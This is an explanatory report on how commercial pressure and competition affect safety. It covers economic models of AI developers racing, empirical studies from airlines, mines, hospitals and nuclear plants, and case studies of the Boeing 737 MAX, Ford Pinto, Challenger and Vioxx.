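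Requiring more safety work also helps less if companies can still choose their speed. When Gan raised every company's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing companies increased their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers safety controls but not speed.

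If companies immediately published every finding about AI capabilities, they would slow to the common rule's pace. No company could get ahead, and each would have reason to consider all the added hazard from its research, since that research would advance everyone's AI. In practice, publication takes time, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what others publish. The model also leaves out the danger that criminals misuse published findings, because it treats catastrophe only as a loss of control over AI.

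### When rivals can hold back

Companies in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time, and can pause or restart in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant pace, slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while the most advanced AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once AI moves past that limit, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the danger tends to grow as AI gets further ahead.

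Suppose two companies racing each other would each increase their profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. If both went only as fast as safety knowledge, their profits would grow by 10% a year without danger. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year, both would earn more by slowing to that pace, even if they cared only about their own losses.

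Companies might still race if each expected the other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh find that a low risk of disaster leads to racing, while a high risk rules out endless racing. In between, both racing and pacing can last, because each is a sensible response to a rival doing the same. Pacing can last because if one company breaks away, the other races to catch up, so the first gains little and makes disaster more likely for itself. Faster progress on safety and greater patience also favour pacing, so profit pressure could work against it if it makes companies less patient.

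The threat of catching up is weaker if a company can hide its progress, because it can build a larger lead before its rivals respond. This makes breaking away more attractive. Transparency therefore makes pacing easier here, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model it makes disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so knowing a rival's position only helps them calculate how much safety to give up. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can also use that knowledge to deter a rival from breaking away. AI companies do keep adjusting their plans, so the second case is more realistic, but only if they can see each other's unreleased AI models.

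### When customers pay for safety

In all these models, a company gains by being early. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy, businesses that buy access to an AI model gain by avoiding its mistakes instead. For instance, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Both the agency and the company that supplies the model can train the chatbot further to make such mistakes rarer.

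Here competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer costly mistakes can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Taking those customers benefits the agency but not the agencies as a group. A prize for the fastest company also moves money between rivals, but a company has to hurry to win it.

The AI model's supplier may still spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's main economic model, the supplier bears no direct cost when the chatbot misbehaves, so it benefits from safety only through the fees that agencies pay. Those fees do not capture everything the agencies gain from a safer chatbot. A minimum safety standard would raise safety spending, but a strict one could make the supplier leave the market.

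Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller mistakes that more training data can reduce. The result depends on the businesses bearing the losses from those mistakes, so it does not apply to a rare disaster that would mostly hurt outsiders.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Critics say that this leaves out what the winner might lose. In the opening game, the $25 million charge fell only on a company that released early. Suppose instead that early release by either company, or by both, creates a danger with an expected cost of $25 million to each of them. One company's payoffs are then:

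| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | −5 |
| Company releases early | 45 | 15 |

Each company now does best by matching its rival, whether that means waiting or releasing early. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other can be trusted to help.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a shared catastrophe will not stop a race because the loss cancels out of each side's decision. This is true if the rival releases early (right-hand column). The company then bears the $25 million loss whatever it does, so it still gains $20 million by releasing early too. But if the rival waits (left-hand column), the loss does not cancel out, because the company can avoid it by also waiting.

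*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, applies this idea to countries and companies trying to build AI far more capable than people. Let p be the probability that such an AI causes a catastrophe, W the gain from building it first without one, and D the loss from a catastrophe. If the other side holds back, building the AI is worth (1 − p)W − pD, while holding back is worth nothing. Holding back is therefore better if

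p > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. So where each side can be confident that the other has stopped, the common argument that defeat would be intolerable is not a reason to race.

*Against racing to AGI (2025)* gives other reasons to doubt that competition is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side instead takes the other's choice as given. If holding back can influence the other side, it may be in a company's own interest.

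The critics are right that a large enough danger changes the game, but this alone does not end a race. In a stag hunt, two sides that expect each other to race will both race. To avoid this, they need a way to check what the other is doing, and both must believe that the danger is large enough. A company that puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% may still want to race even if its rival puts it at 20%. People in charge may also value winning more than the public does, for example because they expect the technology to make them rich or lengthen their lives. With more companies, each has to trust more rivals not to race.

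### Which assumptions decide the answer?

The most important assumption is about what wins business. Competition discourages spending time on testing if customers and investors reward the first company to release, but encourages it if they can recognise a safer product and want to pay for it. Both can be true in one market, for different dangers, so the number of companies alone does not show whether competition makes them less careful. Even in Gan's model, adding companies need not make each of them faster if every company brings its own fixed amount of hazard, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

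It also matters whether one company's restraint makes anyone safer. If a rival would soon build the same dangerous product anyway, a company that stops gives up the profit and prevents little of the danger. Restraint is worth more if rivals respond to it, which they can do only if they see it. Governments or the companies themselves could make it visible by letting outsiders inspect unreleased models.

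In several of the models, a greater danger makes racing less attractive. But companies act on the danger they believe in and the part of the loss they expect to bear. A company that underestimates a catastrophe, or expects others to bear the loss, may race when a better-informed or fully liable company would hold back.

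## What happened to safety in other industries when profit pressure rose?

In theory, profit pressure and competition can improve or worsen safety, so economists have studied industries that record their accidents. Because companies are not assigned debts or owners at random, researchers track the same company as its finances change, or compare companies that got a new owner with similar companies that did not. Comparing how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting gap between the groups. It does not rule out the possibility that investors chose companies that were about to change anyway.

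### When money runs short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 to see whether lower profits led to more accidents the following year. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in the same year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

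This estimate is weak on its own, because chance would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time if profits made no difference. But the estimated effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This counts against the idea that some managers are just good at both making money and preventing crashes. Good management could explain why profitable airlines are safer than unprofitable ones, but not why the same airline has more accidents after a less profitable year, unless its management changed too.

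The pattern came mostly from smaller airlines. The same rise in margin went with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents at these airlines, depending on the model, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare for Rose to be sure that size mattered, so she also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. These showed a clear difference by size. One extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Reports are a doubtful measure of safety, because a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes. Rose suggests that size may matter because large airlines can raise money more easily or because the regulator watches them more closely.

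Safety may suffer most when profits are close to a target, rather than when they are low, because a small saving matters most to managers then. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% by which profit missed or exceeded an airline's goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Rose's model could not have shown this because it only allowed accidents to rise or fall steadily with profit. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel reported a similar pattern in workplace injuries in 2017. Injury rates were higher at companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

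Workplace injuries are more common than plane crashes, so researchers can make finer comparisons. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched official injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009, and compared each workplace with itself over time. When a company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher. Injuries were associated with earlier debt but not with later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

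Debt might still stand in for something else, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three:

- In 2004, a tax holiday let companies bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crunch hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due.
- Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

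In all three cases, injuries fell when cash rose or rose when cash fell. The estimates imply 8.4% to 11.9% fewer injuries for a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow. Each test has weaknesses, so the evidence rests on their agreement. Companies hit by the credit crunch already had a different trend in injuries from other companies, and the oil test covers only 19 affected companies. The tax-holiday result lost statistical significance in one of two models when workplaces were matched within the same industry.

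Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each extra injury lowers a company's value by about $99,000, although they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, companies that cut safety spending when cash is short often hurt their own owners. This suggests that profit pressure leads to the cuts, since the profit motive alone would favour spending on safety.

Lenders can apply this pressure directly. Loan contracts usually set financial conditions, and a lender gains power over a company that breaks them. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. Randall Filer and Devra Golbe, however, found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the 2003 study's sample was small, and that a company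 can cut safety in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

Safety can also worsen during a boom. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. Stopping a conveyor for repairs costs more when the ore on it is worth more. Changes that only gave mines more cash lowered injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw would expect. A price boom both increases the reward for hurrying and provides more money for safety, and in these mines the first effect generally outweighed the second.

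### When the owner changes

Private-equity firms buy companies with investors' money and, usually, a lot of borrowing, hoping to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,674 American nursing homes that such firms bought between 2000 and 2017 with other for-profit homes. The study therefore concerns a stronger push for profit, not the difference between for-profit and nonprofit homes.

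In a simple before-and-after comparison, the death rate among short-stay patients rose by 0.3 percentage points, or 2%, after private-equity firms bought their nursing homes. But the homes had also started to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers relied on patients' tendency to choose a nursing home near where they live, since whether the nearest one belongs to a private-equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is. Patients who went to a private-equity home because it was closer were 11% more likely to die during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

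Staffing changes are a plausible explanation for the extra deaths. Nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and avoid infection, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of care, and high-risk patients seem to have done no worse. The extra deaths were among lower-risk patients. The homes' interest payments more than tripled.

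The method accounts for patient selection better than for the firms' selection of homes. Private-equity firms preferred large, urban homes with lucrative patients, so the result may not apply to the homes they did not buy. The gap between 2% and 11% also shows how much the estimate depends on the correction. A smaller study of Ohio chains used distance in the same way and found little evidence that quality fell, though it did not examine deaths.

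The evidence from hospitals is more mixed. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private-equity firms bought with 259 similar hospitals that they did not. It covered about 4.8 million stays by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Harms that patients suffered in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% at the bought hospitals relative to the others, or 4.6 more cases per 10,000 stays from a base of about 18. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38% even though the hospitals placed 16% fewer lines. Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not change. The counts come from billing records, so changes in how the hospitals recorded complications could account for part of the rise.

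*Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* bears more directly on the profit motive because it compares for-profit hospitals with nonprofits. Surgical patients at for-profit hospitals were 0.48 percentage points more likely to die within 30 days, and medical patients were 1.13 points more likely. Differences in staffing accounted for 40% to 45% of these gaps. At the for-profit hospitals, 81% of nurses doubted that management would fix safety problems, compared with 65% at the nonprofits. The study's weakness is that it compares different hospitals, possibly with different patients, rather than the same hospital under both kinds of owner.

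Other takeovers did no visible harm. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private-equity firms bought primary care practices, and slightly fewer emergency visits. In Germany, deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 9.7% after hospital acquisitions, according to *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke*. The acquired hospitals also became more likely to have a laboratory for treating blocked heart arteries. New owners can add equipment as well as make cuts, but the German result concerns takeovers and does not show that the profit motive reduced deaths.

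The strongest evidence in favour of private equity comes from outside healthcare. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, examined 244 American companies that private-equity firms took off the stock market between 1997 and 2007. Over the next four years, injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% compared with similar workplaces. Surprise inspections found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries. The companies also cut more jobs at their safer sites, so the drop in injuries did not come simply from closing dangerous ones.

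Injuries fell after buyouts even though buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which was found to raise injuries. They fell less at companies that took on more debt, so borrowing may still have done harm while something else did more good. The new owners may have helped by monitoring operations more closely, as executives told the researchers they did. No longer facing pressure from the stock market may also have helped, though the researchers call this explanation speculative. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders traded often, and an earlier version of the study by Cohn and colleagues found no decline at companies that were already private. If the explanation is right, a buyout replaces the pressure to meet the next quarter's forecast with the pressure to pay lenders, and the net effect on injuries depends on how much the company borrows.

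Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared sold and unsold reactors and found that safety improved and electricity output rose after the sales. Her safety measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and unplanned emergency shutdowns ("initiating events"). The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, according to a summary from LSE (2014).

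Later analysis weakened the evidence for this improvement. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's study is therefore stronger evidence that the sales did not noticeably harm reactor safety than that they improved it. Even the first conclusion needs care, because an emergency shutdown also stops a plant from selling electricity, which gave owners a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns. They may not have had the same reason to maintain, say, a backup pump that matters only in a meltdown.

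### When companies compete

Two studies from 2013 reached opposite conclusions about competition. The first, *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers need a pass to keep using their cars, but the exhaust affects other people. Garages with more competitors nearby had considerably higher pass rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The researchers could not observe cheating directly, so they inferred it from pass rates after allowing for differences between vehicles. Some of the gap could therefore reflect unrecorded differences between neighbourhoods.

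In *Death by Market Power*, Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied a 2006 reform that let English patients choose their hospital while the government fixed the price of each treatment. They compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had little real choice. Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competition, without extra spending. One of the main measures was deaths after heart attacks, although people having heart attacks go where the ambulance takes them and don't choose their hospital. The researchers treat these deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital is run. Something else may also have improved hospitals in cities at the same time.

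An earlier English reform had the opposite effect. In the 1990s hospitals competed on price as well as quality, and buyers could see waiting times but had little information about death rates. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that this competition shortened waiting times and raised deaths from heart attacks. Most of the hospitals were state-owned in both periods, so competition could make safety better or worse even without shareholders.

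Competition among American airlines also increased greatly after the government let them set fares and choose routes in 1978, and Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. In nursing homes, research by Ashvin Gandhi and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues discuss, found that private-equity buyers increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. A profit-seeking owner may spend on quality when patients can go elsewhere.

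### Why the results differ

As in the formal models, the effect of competition depended on what customers wanted and could recognise. The state limited price competition in the New York garages and, after 2006, in the English hospitals, so garages had to attract drivers who wanted a certificate and hospitals had to attract patients who wanted good care. Wanting safety was not enough in the English hospitals of the 1990s, because buyers could see the price and the waiting time but not the death rate.

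Nursing-home residents have the same difficulty. They are often too ill to compare homes, and official quality ratings have had little or no effect on their choice. The government supplies 75% of the average home's revenue, so quality can fall without reducing a home's income much. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at homes that relied more than most on Medicare. Workers are better placed than residents to notice a hazard and to demand higher pay for facing it. Injuries also cost the employer money through lost work and higher insurance premiums, so an owner who plans to sell the company in a few years has some reason to reduce injuries.

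Higher prices can make an industry more or less careful, depending partly on whether accidents, precautions or both interrupt production. An emergency shutdown costs a nuclear plant more when electricity is expensive, which gives its owner more reason to prevent one. In a mine, repairs and inspections often interrupt work, so high prices make skipping them more tempting.

Strict regulation may limit how far financial pressure can affect safety. American nuclear operators need a licence and face frequent inspection, so a new owner has little room to cut visible safeguards. The large airlines in Rose's study may have been in a similar position. New York's written emissions rules were strict, but the state relied on garages to enforce them, and those garages earned their income from the drivers they tested.

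Changing who picks and pays the inspector can help. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

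These explanations fit most of the results, but economists worked out several of them after seeing the data, and there are too few studies to test each feature separately. Hospital infections are harder to explain, because they rose after private-equity purchases even though Medicare pays less to hospitals with poor infection records. The penalty may have been smaller than the saving from cutting staff, or managers may not have connected the penalty with the staff cuts.

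### Which of these features AI shares

Frontier AI resembles the safer cases when its failures are small and frequent, because paying customers notice them and can leave. A frontier developer is closer to the New York garages when the harms are rare and severe, because customers cannot easily detect them and outsiders would suffer most of the damage.

Precautions also tend to cost AI companies more income than accidents do. A month of extra testing delays revenue by a month, but when someone commits fraud with a model, the company can keep serving its other customers. It can choose whether to withdraw a model after an accident, whereas a reactor that has shut down sells no electricity. With demand for AI growing quickly, the mining study is a reason not to take too much comfort from a developer's cash reserves. Anthropic can pay for more safety work than a struggling airline could, but it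 also has more to gain from each month it saves.

Rose's main result is harder to apply to OpenAI. It concerns margin differences of 7.6 points among established airlines, while OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, a margin of about −109%. OpenAI's investors also expected losses, so a loss of this size need not put its managers under the same strain. The studies of profit targets and buyouts may be more relevant as AI companies sell shares to the public. A listed developer will face quarterly forecasts, and other companies seem to have had more injuries when they barely met theirs.

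AI also lacks the kind of regulator that limits what a nuclear operator can cut. In the United States, developers don't need a license to release a frontier model. Outside evaluators could provide some of the missing scrutiny, but if developers choose and pay them, they will have the same reason to be lenient as the New York garages. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a third party should assign the evaluators and check their work.

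Nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Researchers could instead study more common events, such as safety tests that a company shortened before a release or safeguards that users got around, and see whether they increase when money is short or a rival is close. They would need comparable records from several developers, including records that make the developers look bad.

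## How does commercial pressure reach a safety decision inside an organisation?

Investigations of single disasters can show who decided what, and why, because courts and legislatures force organisations to hand over their emails, test results and minutes. Injury records can show that safety got worse when money ran short, but they rarely include this detail about decisions.

### Boeing: from a rival's engine to a pilot's manual

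Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes in detail how commercial aims shaped the plane. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

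In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines meant to cut fuel use by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737 and that a new small plane was probably the right answer. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated the cost of this at about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

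Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the new one without training in a flight simulator, which would save airlines time and money. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required simulator sessions. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million a plane, so the discount would have taken only about 7% to 8% of it. The wider sales appeal of a plane that required no simulator training was probably worth more. Boeing was telling customers that pilots would not need the training two years before the FAA made its decision.

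The larger engines had to sit further forward and higher, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to correct this, and recognised early that the new software put the training goal at risk. Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because, according to minutes of a June 2013 meeting, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The same year, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator because of its cost and the risk to the training goal. Boeing's own documents link both decisions to its commercial aim.

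Commercial pressure is less directly connected to the decision to let MCAS act on a single sensor. Boeing already had a version of MCAS on a military tanker that used two sensors, and in 2015 an employee asked whether the 737's version was vulnerable if its one sensor failed. Boeing expected pilots to notice a malfunction and correct it. That assumption made one sensor look tolerable and supported the claim that pilots needed little training. But in a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and found the result "catastrophic". The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, though the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

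In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether anyone had coordinated the two steps. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The group, which was responsible for training requirements, then deleted MCAS from its training report, so U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too, according to a statement quoted by The Gate. In 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. A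 jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

The crashes also had causes other than commercial pressure. A mechanic had fitted a badly repaired sensor to the Indonesian plane. The crew of its previous flight had survived the same fault by switching off the motor that MCAS controlled, but their captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know.

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the most it could have owed Southwest. If the only gain was avoiding the Southwest discount, Boeing's choices made financial sense only if they added less than about a 2% chance of such a loss. They may have been bad for its shareholders as well as its passengers. But the people designing the plane had a training goal to meet and would not have to pay for the loss themselves.

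The criminal penalty was much smaller, at $487.2 million under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). That was the most the law allowed and roughly the profit on 32 to 41 planes. Boeing also agreed to pay victims' families another $444.5 million and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the trial judge thought dismissing the case was against the public interest but that he had no authority to stop it. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

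### What the Ford Pinto memo was for

The story of the Ford Pinto, the most famous example of a company choosing profit over safety, is partly a myth. Ford began selling the small, cheap car in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because it had calculated, using a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life, that making them sooner would not be profitable.

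According to the extract of Ford's analysis that Mother Jones (1977) printed, the changes would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. The benefit was $49.5 million, at $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle. The cost was $137 million, at $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles. Later accounts, such as EBSCO's, add that Ford had found it cheaper to pay for lawsuits than to fix the car.

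The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto was already on sale, so the car's designers could not have used it. The memo was for the federal road-safety regulator, which had proposed a stricter rule on fuel leaks. It covered vehicles from all manufacturers and dealt with leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a death cost society, not a measure of Ford's legal bills.

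Economists, too, recommend weighing costs against harm to everybody. A better objection is that the memo's value for a life was too low. With its other figures unchanged, the improvements would have been worth their cost at a value of about $690,000 or more per death. American regulators now use values well above that, even after adjusting for inflation.

Schwartz also found that the car was less deadly than its reputation suggested. *Pinto Madness* put the number of deaths at 500 or more, while the regulator counted 27 in rear-end fires. The Pinto's share of fatal accidents involving fire roughly matched its share of cars on the road, although it did worse in the rear-end collisions that made it notorious.

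There is still evidence that Ford saved money on a known hazard. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineer, said that executives knew of ways to reduce the danger for less than $20 a car, according to EBSCO. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford, citing a 1971 company document that recommended postponing better fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Epstein recounts that critics also accused Ford of rushing to sell a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. If Ford held its engineers to limits like these, the limits could have ruled out a stronger tank without anyone putting a dollar value on a life. This evidence does not prove a crime, and an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980.

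### Challenger and the pressure to launch

NASA, the American space agency, has no shareholders, so the loss of its space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 helps test whether this pattern requires a profit motive. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the shuttle's booster rockets on an unusually cold morning, and all seven crew members died.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged this advice, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers,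 later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule, but the records led her to conclude that they had mostly followed the rules. The shuttle's O-rings had been damaged on several earlier flights. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until damage that the design did not allow for seemed normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights to win political support, and by 1986 its staff treated the schedule as an ordinary part of technical work. On her account, they no longer saw a conflict between the schedule and the crew's safety, so nobody had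 to choose the schedule over the crew.

Profit was still a possible influence in the Challenger case, because Thiokol was a private company negotiating its next contract with NASA. A presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer", though Vaughan gave this commercial motive less weight. But the demand to launch came from NASA, a public agency, which lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Investigators again found that engineers had to prove a flight was unsafe before managers would act.

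The FAA, another public body, also failed in the Boeing case. About six weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Taking shareholders out of an organisation therefore does not remove the pressure, although we cannot tell from these cases how much shareholders add to it.

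### When the seller pays for the evidence

Commercial pressure can also affect what people know about a danger, since companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled earlier research that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The risk ratios below show how often sponsored studies had each feature relative to the others, with 1 meaning no difference.

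| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would. The result for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

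Companies may test more promising treatments, which could explain the better results of sponsored studies but not why their conclusions matched their own results less often. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A company can follow all these procedures and still favour its product, for example by comparing it with a weak dose of a rival's drug or by not publishing a disappointing trial.

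Merck's painkiller Vioxx shows how such choices can hide a danger. Merck designed a large trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug. The published paper, which appeared in 2000, reported that it was, but also reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and 4 among those taking naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Since no patients took a placebo, the trial could not show whether this was right or whether Vioxx caused heart attacks.

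The editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, later objected that the paper left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The researchers replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems. That date was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the researchers spent longer counting the drug's benefits than this possible harm.

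Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal (2008) found a similar problem in two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In April 2001 an internal Merck analysis counted 34 deaths among patients taking Vioxx and 12 among a similar number taking a placebo. In July the company gave the FDA, the American drug regulator, figures based on another method, which showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on the placebo. Psaty and Kronmal learned of the internal analysis from lawsuits against Merck in which they had advised the plaintiffs, and Merck disputed their account.

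Vioxx earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003. The company withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the colon found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with a placebo. Merck had paid for the trial and acted on the result, so sponsorship did not stop it from finding the danger. But the decisive evidence came five years after Vioxx went on sale, from a trial designed to answer another question.

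### How the pressure travels

In several of these cases, managers fixed a date or a cost before they knew how much safety work the product would need. Boeing signed its contract with Southwest eleven months before the simulator test that took more than ten seconds. By then, acting on the result could have cost at least $1 million a plane. Once managers set such a target, engineers may have to reject any safety feature that would make the product miss it, however useful, when earlier they could have weighed the feature against its price.

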